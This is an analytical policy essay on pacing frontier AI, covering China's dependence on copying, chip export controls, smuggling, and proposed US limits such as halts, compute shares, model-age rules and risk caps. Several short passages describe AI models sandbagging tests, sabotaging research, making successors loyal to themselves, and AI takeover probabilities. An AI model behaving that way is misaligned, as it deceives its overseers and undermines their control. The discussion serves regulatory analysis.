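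The gap between American and Chinese models has been steady since 2023, possibly because Chinese developers copy American ones. Compute alone could also explain it, since Epoch AI suspects that the ratio between the two countries' compute has stayed about the same. If compute is the explanation, Chinese models would keep improving through an American pause for as long as China kept adding chips.

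### How much delay a lead can buy

A simple model with illustrative round numbers, not a published forecast, makes the disagreement easier to see. Let L be the lead in months, and suppose both countries normally make one month of progress per month. Let d be the share of the follower's pace that depends on the leader's. At d = 0 an American halt would not slow the follower, and at d = 1 the follower would halt too. Let s be the leader's speed as a fraction of full speed, so s = 0 is a full stop.

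The follower then moves at a speed of (1 − d) + ds, because its own part continues and the dependent part shrinks with the leader's speed. The leader moves at speed s. Subtracting one from the other, the follower gains (1 − d)(1 − s) months of progress on the leader every month, so the lead lasts

L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months.

In each of those months the leader gives up 1 − s months of progress. Multiplying the two makes s drop out, and the total delay is L / (1 − d) months, however hard the leader brakes. For a lead of six months:

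| Share of pace that depends on the leader (d) | How long the lead lasts at a full stop | How long it lasts at half speed | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1/3 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 1/2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2/3 | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |

If half of China's pace depends on America's, the United States could stop completely for 12 months before China caught up. Slowing down instead would spread the same delay over more time. At half speed, the lead would last 24 months, but the United States would lose only half a month of progress in each.

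The AI Futures Project estimates a catch-up time of about a year, which is consistent with this account. Using that estimate in the formula gives a d of two thirds if the lead is four months, one half if it is six and one third if it is eight. That range is sensible given how little anyone has measured, but the estimate is forecasters' judgement and does not independently confirm the formula.

The most doubtful assumption is that d stays constant. Fudan University expects a crackdown on distillation to cause a shortage of good synthetic data at first and then to push Chinese developers to innovate more themselves. An American pause would give them the same incentive. Suppose that d is one half for the first four months after a full stop, then falls to zero because Chinese companies have hired their own experts and built their own practice tasks. They would gain two months on the Americans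 in the first four months and close the remaining four-month gap in another four, catching up after eight months instead of 12.

The delay then depends on how much the leader slows down. If it moves at half speed and the follower's dependence again collapses after four months, the lead lasts 14 months and the delay is only seven. Most of that delay comes after the dependence has ended. But a leader moving at half speed still releases things worth copying, so Chinese companies would have less reason to stop copying. In either case, the delay is at least six months, the original lead, as long as the follower does not exceed its old pace. More chips or its own automated research could push it past that pace.

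A second weakness is that the formula ties the follower's speed to the leader's current speed, when much of what Chinese developers copy already exists. If American companies stopped today but left their best models on sale, a follower six months behind could keep distilling from them. It might catch up in only six months, and would slow to half speed only after that. A year into the pause, Chinese models would then be three months ahead. Dependence on existing models therefore does little to stop China from catching up, though it makes it hard for China to get far ahead.

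Distillation complicates some plans. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for building new models. Companies would keep earning revenue, but anyone with a fraudulent account could still use the models. To get the full 12 months, such a pause would need much better protection against distillation.

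### Withholding models is not slowing down

American companies could also leave rivals with nothing to copy without slowing down themselves. Epoch AI mentions that they might keep their most powerful models in-house or sell them only to selected customers, and *America First* proposed a slower release schedule for much the same purpose. In the speed model, the United States would continue at full speed while China fell back to 1 − d. If d is one half, a six-month lead grows to 12 months within a year. If the United States then stopped completely, China would need 24 months to catch up.

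That makes withholding attractive as preparation for a pause, although the risky work inside the companies would continue at full speed in the meantime. Withholding is also hard to do thoroughly. Once one Chinese company has copied an ability and published its model's weights, all the others can distill from that model, so withholding has to work against every one of them. Ideas also leak through research papers. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish much of their safety research during a slowdown, but it makes exceptions for code that would reveal how their models work because it recognizes that such openness helps competitors.

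### Theft as a reason to slow down

The discussion so far assumes that China has to do its own work to make progress, even if that work is only copying. A government that can steal model weights can skip that work, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown combined with better security could enlarge the American lead. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose that a superhuman model is 12 months away at full speed, and that companies need 15 months to secure their systems. If they race, the model arrives three months before their systems are secure, and theft could reduce the American lead to almost nothing. If they stop development for three months and work on security throughout, they can protect the model when it arrives. With d at one half, the stop would shorten a six-month American lead by a month and a half, leaving four and a half months.

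How much of its lead the United States keeps depends on which models are stolen before it can secure them. If China steals the last unprotected model, the lead shrinks to the gap between that model and its protected successor. A government would want that gap to be large, which is a reason to slow down early, while the models worth stealing are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slow progress at lower levels of capability, where protection is poor, limits what competitors can steal or distill.

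A US pause would slow China only if American companies used it to improve their security. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights because the researchers who know them can change employers. If the companies protected only the weights, China could still obtain the algorithms and build its own versions of the models as fast as its chips allowed.

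## Control of chips and computing power

A Chinese developer with nothing left to copy could still advance on its own, at a pace that depends heavily on its compute. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, reports that Anthropic and other supporters of strict export controls conclude from this that the United States can pace its own AI only if China slows down too. Chip controls are the main way to slow China without its consent.

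### From design to data centre

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, and factories then print the designs onto silicon. Five suppliers make most of the machines these factories use. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists them as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Lithography machines draw the circuits with light, and ASML's most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light. Older machines can approach the same detail only by exposing a layer several times, which is slower and more error-prone.

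The result is a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Ordinary memory supplies data too slowly and would leave the die idle much of the time, so leading AI chips also contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. During packaging, the manufacturer mounts logic and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, whose owners often rent out the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own hardly any of the chips they use.

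| Step | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Chipmaking machines | US (41% of value added), Europe (24%), Japan (24%) | SMEE and others, far behind in lithography |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with about half TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, about two generations behind |
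| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Huawei's manufacturing partners |
| Data centres and cloud rental | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle (US) | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |

American companies lead in chip design and data centres but depend on Taiwan and South Korea for much of the production in between. Cutting off access also takes effect faster at some steps than at others. A cloud company can end a rental contract within days, but a factory that cannot buy new lithography machines can keep using its old ones for years.

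### How American law reaches foreign factories

Washington can forbid Nvidia to sell to China. To control what foreign factories make, it uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants whose key equipment is a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so if a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the chip needs an American licence even though no American firm took part in the sale.

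The rule works without Taiwan's agreement because TSMC could lose American machines, spare parts and customers if it broke it. But TSMC can only refuse an order if it knows the chips are for a banned buyer. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC-made logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, years after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC.

American control over chipmaking machines is weaker. The Netherlands has worked with Washington since 2019 to keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China other machines, components and servicing. In the testimony *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, calls this the core gap in American policy. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would push the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching limits. If they refused,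 Washington could apply its own law to foreign machines that rely on American technology.

The United States can control Nvidia's sales largely by itself, but lasting limits on China's own chip production need Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Washington could override its allies' objections and restrict exports of foreign equipment that contains American parts, but each time it does so, it gives ASML and Tokyo Electron another reason to replace those parts.

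### What other countries can withhold

Taiwan has the most powerful chokepoint outside the United States, because a halt at TSMC would stop most new AI chips at once. American AI would be hit hardest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. South Korea could do similar damage by withholding high-bandwidth memory, although American buyers could still get some from Micron. A Dutch embargo on ASML's lithography machines, or a German embargo on the Zeiss optics inside the most advanced ones, would act slowly because existing machines would keep running until they needed parts or servicing. A Japanese embargo could act faster, because Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals that advanced factories use up as they print chips.

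Any of these countries could slow frontier AI development alone by imposing an embargo. But an embargo cannot make an American company test its models more carefully, and any country that imposed one would be defying the United States, an ally it relies on for security. Refusing to join American controls is a more practical use of their power.

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons, and is the main source of gallium and germanium, which chips and optical equipment require. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported in November that Beijing's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if the two sides did not resolve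 their dispute over the latest chip rules.

Such threats have worked before. In 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own at least a half share. Feith says the administration shelved this rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, so blacklisted companies could keep buying through their subsidiaries. A government that wants to keep its chip controls during a long pause therefore also needs stockpiles of these minerals or other suppliers.

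### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI estimated these shares by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' reports. It weighted each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

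Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips, in H100-equivalents, in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells, which gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

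The median estimate of smuggled compute would raise China's share of world compute from 5% to about 8%, and the top of the range to roughly an eighth. Smuggling thus supplied perhaps a third of China's AI compute, but China still has far less than the United States.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling of servers into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because trade records often disagree. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, note that China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. A Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's records but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.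 The figures also include ordinary servers that can be sold to China legally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman consider price stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much. They estimate that this trade is worth around $11 billion or more in 2026.

Authorities catch little of it. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap for 2024 and 2025. In a larger case, American prosecutors in March charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. He pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

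### What Huawei can make

China's alternative to importing AI chips is to make its own, and Huawei is its leading designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% on the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

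Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. About a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only around 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as China can make for Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, up from three. Together, these give Nvidia roughly a hundredfold advantage, so Huawei's output could be only 1% of Nvidia's if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that supply, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's.

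These figures compare only two companies, and omit Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers as well as Google and Amazon, which design large numbers of chips for themselves. Peak speeds probably overstate Huawei's performance, because its software makes poorer use of the hardware. The 2028 figure is the least certain, since it depends on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM.

### The rules in December 2026

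American policy on chip sales to China has reversed repeatedly. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, recounts that the Trump administration banned Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just below the legal limits, in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later. In December 2025 it approved the far more powerful H200, subject to a 25% tariff. A January 2026 rule caps shipments of each approved chip at half its American sales, which would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of its own factories in 2026. No H200s had arrived by April, and Feith suspects that Beijing's reluctance had as much to do with this as American discipline. Sales of Blackwell chips to China are still banned.

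Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November now restricts this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across data centres that operate as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot buy chips for local customers and then rent them to Alibaba. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

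The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

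Moonshot expects the rule to hurt it if enforcement is strict. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, the company thinks the time between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 for the same reason.

If Moonshot is right and typical of its rivals, losing compute could greatly lengthen the time China needs to catch up during an American pause. With a six-month American lead and half of China's pace dependent on American progress, China would need 12 months to catch up after a full American stop, or 24 if the loss of compute also halved the pace Chinese developers can sustain by themselves. But Moonshot's expectation concerns a complete cut-off, which smuggling and licences make unlikely, and a company that releases models half as often may make larger advances each time.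 Developers with more data centres inside China would also lose less.

Congress wants to go further. In early December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the package's text, released on 8 December, included three chip measures. They would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make businesses track their chips, and enact a softened version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. The House had not yet voted when the text was released.

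Giving Congress the power to block chip exports may not constrain the president much. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that a House committee passed in January would give Congress 30 days to block a sale of chips such as the H200, but Congress would need enough votes to override a veto if the president was determined to allow the sale. Khawam notes that Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s and has introduced about 300 resolutions to block them, none of which succeeded. A flat ban, such as the one on Blackwell chips, would constrain the president much more.

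### Whether controls defeat themselves

Opponents argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Chinese suppliers already hold 41% of the country's AI server market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. David Sacks argued as White House AI czar that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips. A related objection, published by Brookings, is that extending the controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market.

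Feith replies that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable controls. He argues that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules, and that selling it chips would only subsidise that drive. Beijing's conduct supports him, because a government that limits its own imports will not let American sales create much dependence. When Washington offered H20 and then H200 chips, the Chinese government told companies to hold back on buying them, and those it later let import chips reportedly had to buy Chinese ones as well.

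The 41% is also a share of a market that controls have kept small. Controls can lead China to put more effort into making chips and still leave it with far less compute for years. For a pause of a year or two, China's supply of compute matters more than that added effort. The opponents' argument is much stronger over a decade, because new Chinese factories would permanently reduce American leverage.

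The second objection is that better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek has shown. The American Action Forum compares this to the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. Supporters of controls usually answer that Americans can adopt the same methods.

That answer holds in a race, but not if the United States pauses, because Chinese developers would then need only to reach a fixed level of capability, and each gain in efficiency lowers the compute this takes. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would have enough after a little more than two years, without any new chips. Progress would probably be slower if American researchers contributed less, but controls could still only delay China's catching up.

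### Denial or bargaining

Rhodium Group modelled two policies. In one, the United States bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. In the other, it cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws permission for H200 sales. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

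| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict denial | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict denial leaves the United States further ahead in every case, but a successful Chinese chip industry would remove much of the benefit. Rhodium Group considers neither policy likely and expects an inconsistent policy between the two, because fear of retaliation and rivalries in the White House keep Washington from committing to either.

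The two uses of controls, denial and bargaining, conflict because Washington can bargain with the controls only if it might lift them, which would end the denial. Past administrations refused to negotiate over national security controls, but the present one has treated them as part of trade policy. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the new rule appeared. The deadline for extending the two countries' trade truce is 10 January. If Washington gives up chip controls in exchange for minerals or farm exports, it will have less to rely on in a pause.

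The United States could instead offer China compute in return for a slowdown that inspectors can verify, which would serve the same purpose as denying it compute. Rented compute suits this bargain better than chips. Once H200s are in China, the United States cannot take them back, and China could use them to break the agreement. An American cloud provider can monitor roughly how much compute a Chinese customer uses and can cut off access. Renting would make China depend on American compute, which it is spending heavily to avoid, so it would probably rent only while its own chips fell short and keep building chip factories in the meantime.

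## Ways to limit the pace of AI inside one country

Chip controls slow foreign developers, but to slow American ones, Washington would have to limit something inside the companies that outsiders can measure. In August the AI Futures Project suggested four ways to do this: a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for safer purposes, an age limit on the models that help with AI research, and a cap on risk. The project would start with the halt, which needs almost no preparation, and then move to rules that work better but are harder to run. All four work best with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to the companies. Amodei also called for such evaluators in September.

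### Controlling what companies do with their compute

The simplest way to halt AI progress is to require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Chips without a customer would sit idle, and evaluators would only have to check that the customers' work was real.

A company could cheat by paying another firm to generate training data with its models and then buying the data back, which would look like ordinary customer service on paper. It could also keep its customers' conversations and train on them. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. It thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the halt if penalties were harsh. But companies could still generate data in advance for later use, and their engineers could find more efficient ways to run models, which would make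 each chip more useful once training resumed.

Such a halt also leaves no compute for safety research. The second option therefore reserves about 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including training. But safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more capable. The company also knows far more about its own research than any regulator does.

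The AI Futures Project tries to avoid that judgement by requiring companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers who must publish everything may avoid working with their company's newest models and code, which would make their findings less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, so that companies would do little harm even if they misused all of it, and raise the share once the exceptions to publication work well. Even then it expects some misuse, and its forecasts assume that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on them.

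Fixed shares also allow more compute as companies buy more chips. If a company tripled its compute in a year, its 5% would equal 15% of its original compute. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities were rising, measured by something like Epoch AI's index with private tests added. Companies might respond by training models to do badly on those tests (sandbagging). The group thinks evaluators could usually detect this by training the model a little further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by having other AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had trained models to sandbag.

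Limits on compute slow AI development mostly in its early stages, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather slow development later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. Slowing down early is more attractive if American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft.

### Keeping the newest models out of research

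The third option is to delay the use of new models in automated AI research. Companies could build stronger models and sell them immediately, but would have to wait nine months after a model's training ended before using it in their own AI research. The public would then get each new model before the company's researchers did, and have some time to adapt. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims.

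Limiting researchers to old AI assistants slows the late stages of AI development more than the early ones. The limit is a minor nuisance while AI contributes little to research, but it becomes a severe handicap once AI does most of the work. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

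Amodei has proposed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how much each wait would matter.

| Wait | Task length the permitted model can handle, compared with the newest |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 68% |
| 90 days | 57% |
| 9 months | 18% |

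These figures assume steady progress, but AI improves in jumps as new models arrive, and the rule itself would slow progress. Still, two weeks hardly changes what researchers can do with AI, while nine months removes most of the newest model's advantage.

To enforce such a rule, evaluators have to see what a company's staff use its models for and decide what counts as AI research. Testing, monitoring and safety work would ideally be exempt, but a company could use each exemption to hide other research. As one solution, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing safety research only on the compute whose results the company must publish.

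A Californian bill, SB 27, shows how much depends on the drafting. It combines an age rule with a cap on the share of compute that goes to research. The AI Futures Project had advised choosing between compute shares and an age rule, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, argue that the bill's two limits work well together, since the cap acts immediately and the age rule slows later stages. They support the bill but found several ways around it:

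- Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Methods improve so fast that a new model just under the threshold could probably beat the older, larger one that the age rule allows.
- Startups could do research with a big developer's newest model, and their findings could make their way back to that developer.
- Each developer may choose how to count its computing operations, and would naturally pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.
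- Independent checks of the reported figures begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

Legislators could fix the first problem by dropping the exemption. Outsourced research is harder to stop, because the government would have to watch the developers' customers as well.

### Capping the risk itself

Limits on compute and model age restrict harmless work as well as dangerous work. Under the fourth option, the government would instead set a maximum level of risk. Several independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

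If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model rather than the company, a compute limit would let the company continue with that model, only more slowly, while a risk cap would require it to withdraw the model or show that it had fixed the problem. The cap would also reward companies for choosing safer designs that cost more to run, and let them move quickly when they had strong evidence of safety. Since the danger probably grows as models become more capable, the cap would slow the late stages of AI development most.

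But the regulator would be measuring expert opinion, which companies could influence by hiding warning signs or pressing assessors for lower estimates. A hostile government could also press assessors to punish a company it disliked, which is harder under a compute limit that treats every company alike. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. If it means that a billion people are dead, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before. Defining it as the point when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres may leave time to act, but that point is harder to identify. METR has published a risk report on AI companies, but it contains no numerical estimates of the kind this scheme needs.

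### What a risk of 1% a month adds up to

The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap by supposing that three frontier companies at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It estimates a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under the regime. It concludes that the regime could allow each company an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

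If every company runs the same risk r each month, and the companies' risks are independent, then the total risk over n company-months is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all 54 safely is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%, close to the intended 40%.

However, the transition takes 18 months only at full speed. If the regime adds a year, there are 90 company-months, and a limit of 1% per company-month allows a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the limit must be about 0.57%.

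| Companies | Months | Monthly risk per company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 18 | 1% | 42% |
| 4 | 18 | 1% | 52% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.57% | 40% |

The first row is the full-speed case. Compared with that, taking an extra year is worthwhile only if each month also becomes much safer. Cutting the total risk from 75% to 40% requires the monthly risk to fall by more than three quarters. The table also shows that a fixed monthly cap permits more total risk the longer development takes and the more companies take part. A government that cared about total risk would do better to set a limit for the whole period and divide it among the companies.

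The inputs are guesses that the AI Futures Project offers only as an example, and it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. The risk would also vary from month to month, and the total risk would be lower if all three companies were likely to fail for the same reason. No assessor has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, so probably no one could tell a risk of 0.57% from one of 1%.

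Either limit would be extremely lax by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk of an accident that could kill everyone is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but the legislation he outlined in November would still give the government considerable control over its pace. His five principles, as described by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, are:

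1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators check each company's safety practices.
4. A much stronger model has to wait before it can help build the next one.
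5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The second and fifth principles resemble a risk cap without a numerical limit, and the fourth is a weaker form of the age rule. Even a 90-day wait would be only a third as long as the AI Futures Project suggests. It would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by advancing in many small steps. None of the five principles limits how much compute a company may use for research.

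Still, they go well beyond Anthropic's earlier position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. The power to stop a training run inside a company matters much more for pacing, because it applies before there is anything to release.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants for the whole industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. This supports legislation, since a law would slow competitors too. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

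Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model from November until at least January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This somewhat supports the hope that a slowdown would make models harder to steal, although the number of issues alone is a poor measure of how serious they were.

### Preparing before slowing down

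The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that officials decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies began such research, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute into safety research, stronger public defences or wider use of existing models.

IFP does not set the thresholds, and its version of pacing might still allow capabilities to improve much faster than today. Many who signed the July letter seem to have the same thing in mind. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Dean Ball, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The AI Futures Project hopes for a far greater slowdown, so people who appear to agree on pacing differ widely on how fast AI should advance.

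For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures. They include:

- at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability;
- mandatory reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers;
- a demonstration data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing;
- tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights.

IFP chose these measures by five criteria. The measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They should also avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse, and should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.

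The last of these criteria would be hard for any purely American limit on the pace of AI to meet, because the limit would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. IFP's measures avoid this problem because they mostly give the government more information or lengthen the American lead. But they do little to slow AI development, so Congress or the White House would still have to impose limits if the danger became clear.

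A government that waits for a threshold before acting could have very little time. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August, but METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. In December, Lifland and colleagues wrote that one of them expects a superhuman AI researcher by around May 2027, and the rest expect one later that year. These are early forecasts, but if they are even roughly right, the government may have only months to pass a law and hire evaluators. The AI Futures Project is divided over whether to slow down sharply now, but all its members would start moderate limits immediately as practice.

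### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Karpf's main worry about embedded evaluators, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that they would depend on the companies they watch. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it. Karpf instead compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

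He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the company paid evaluators the same salary, they would depend on it for their income.

Amodei's November principles answer the first objection, because the law would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. The principles don't solve the problem of pay. Public funding would help, as would a ban on taking a job at a company soon after inspecting it, but either could make good evaluators harder to recruit. The AI Futures Project also mentions using staff from competing companies, who would have little reason to be lenient but would see their rivals' secrets.

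### Whether the leading companies would write the rules for themselves

Critics on the left and right accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), in the left-wing New Republic, calls for regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that he wants the government to require testing and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

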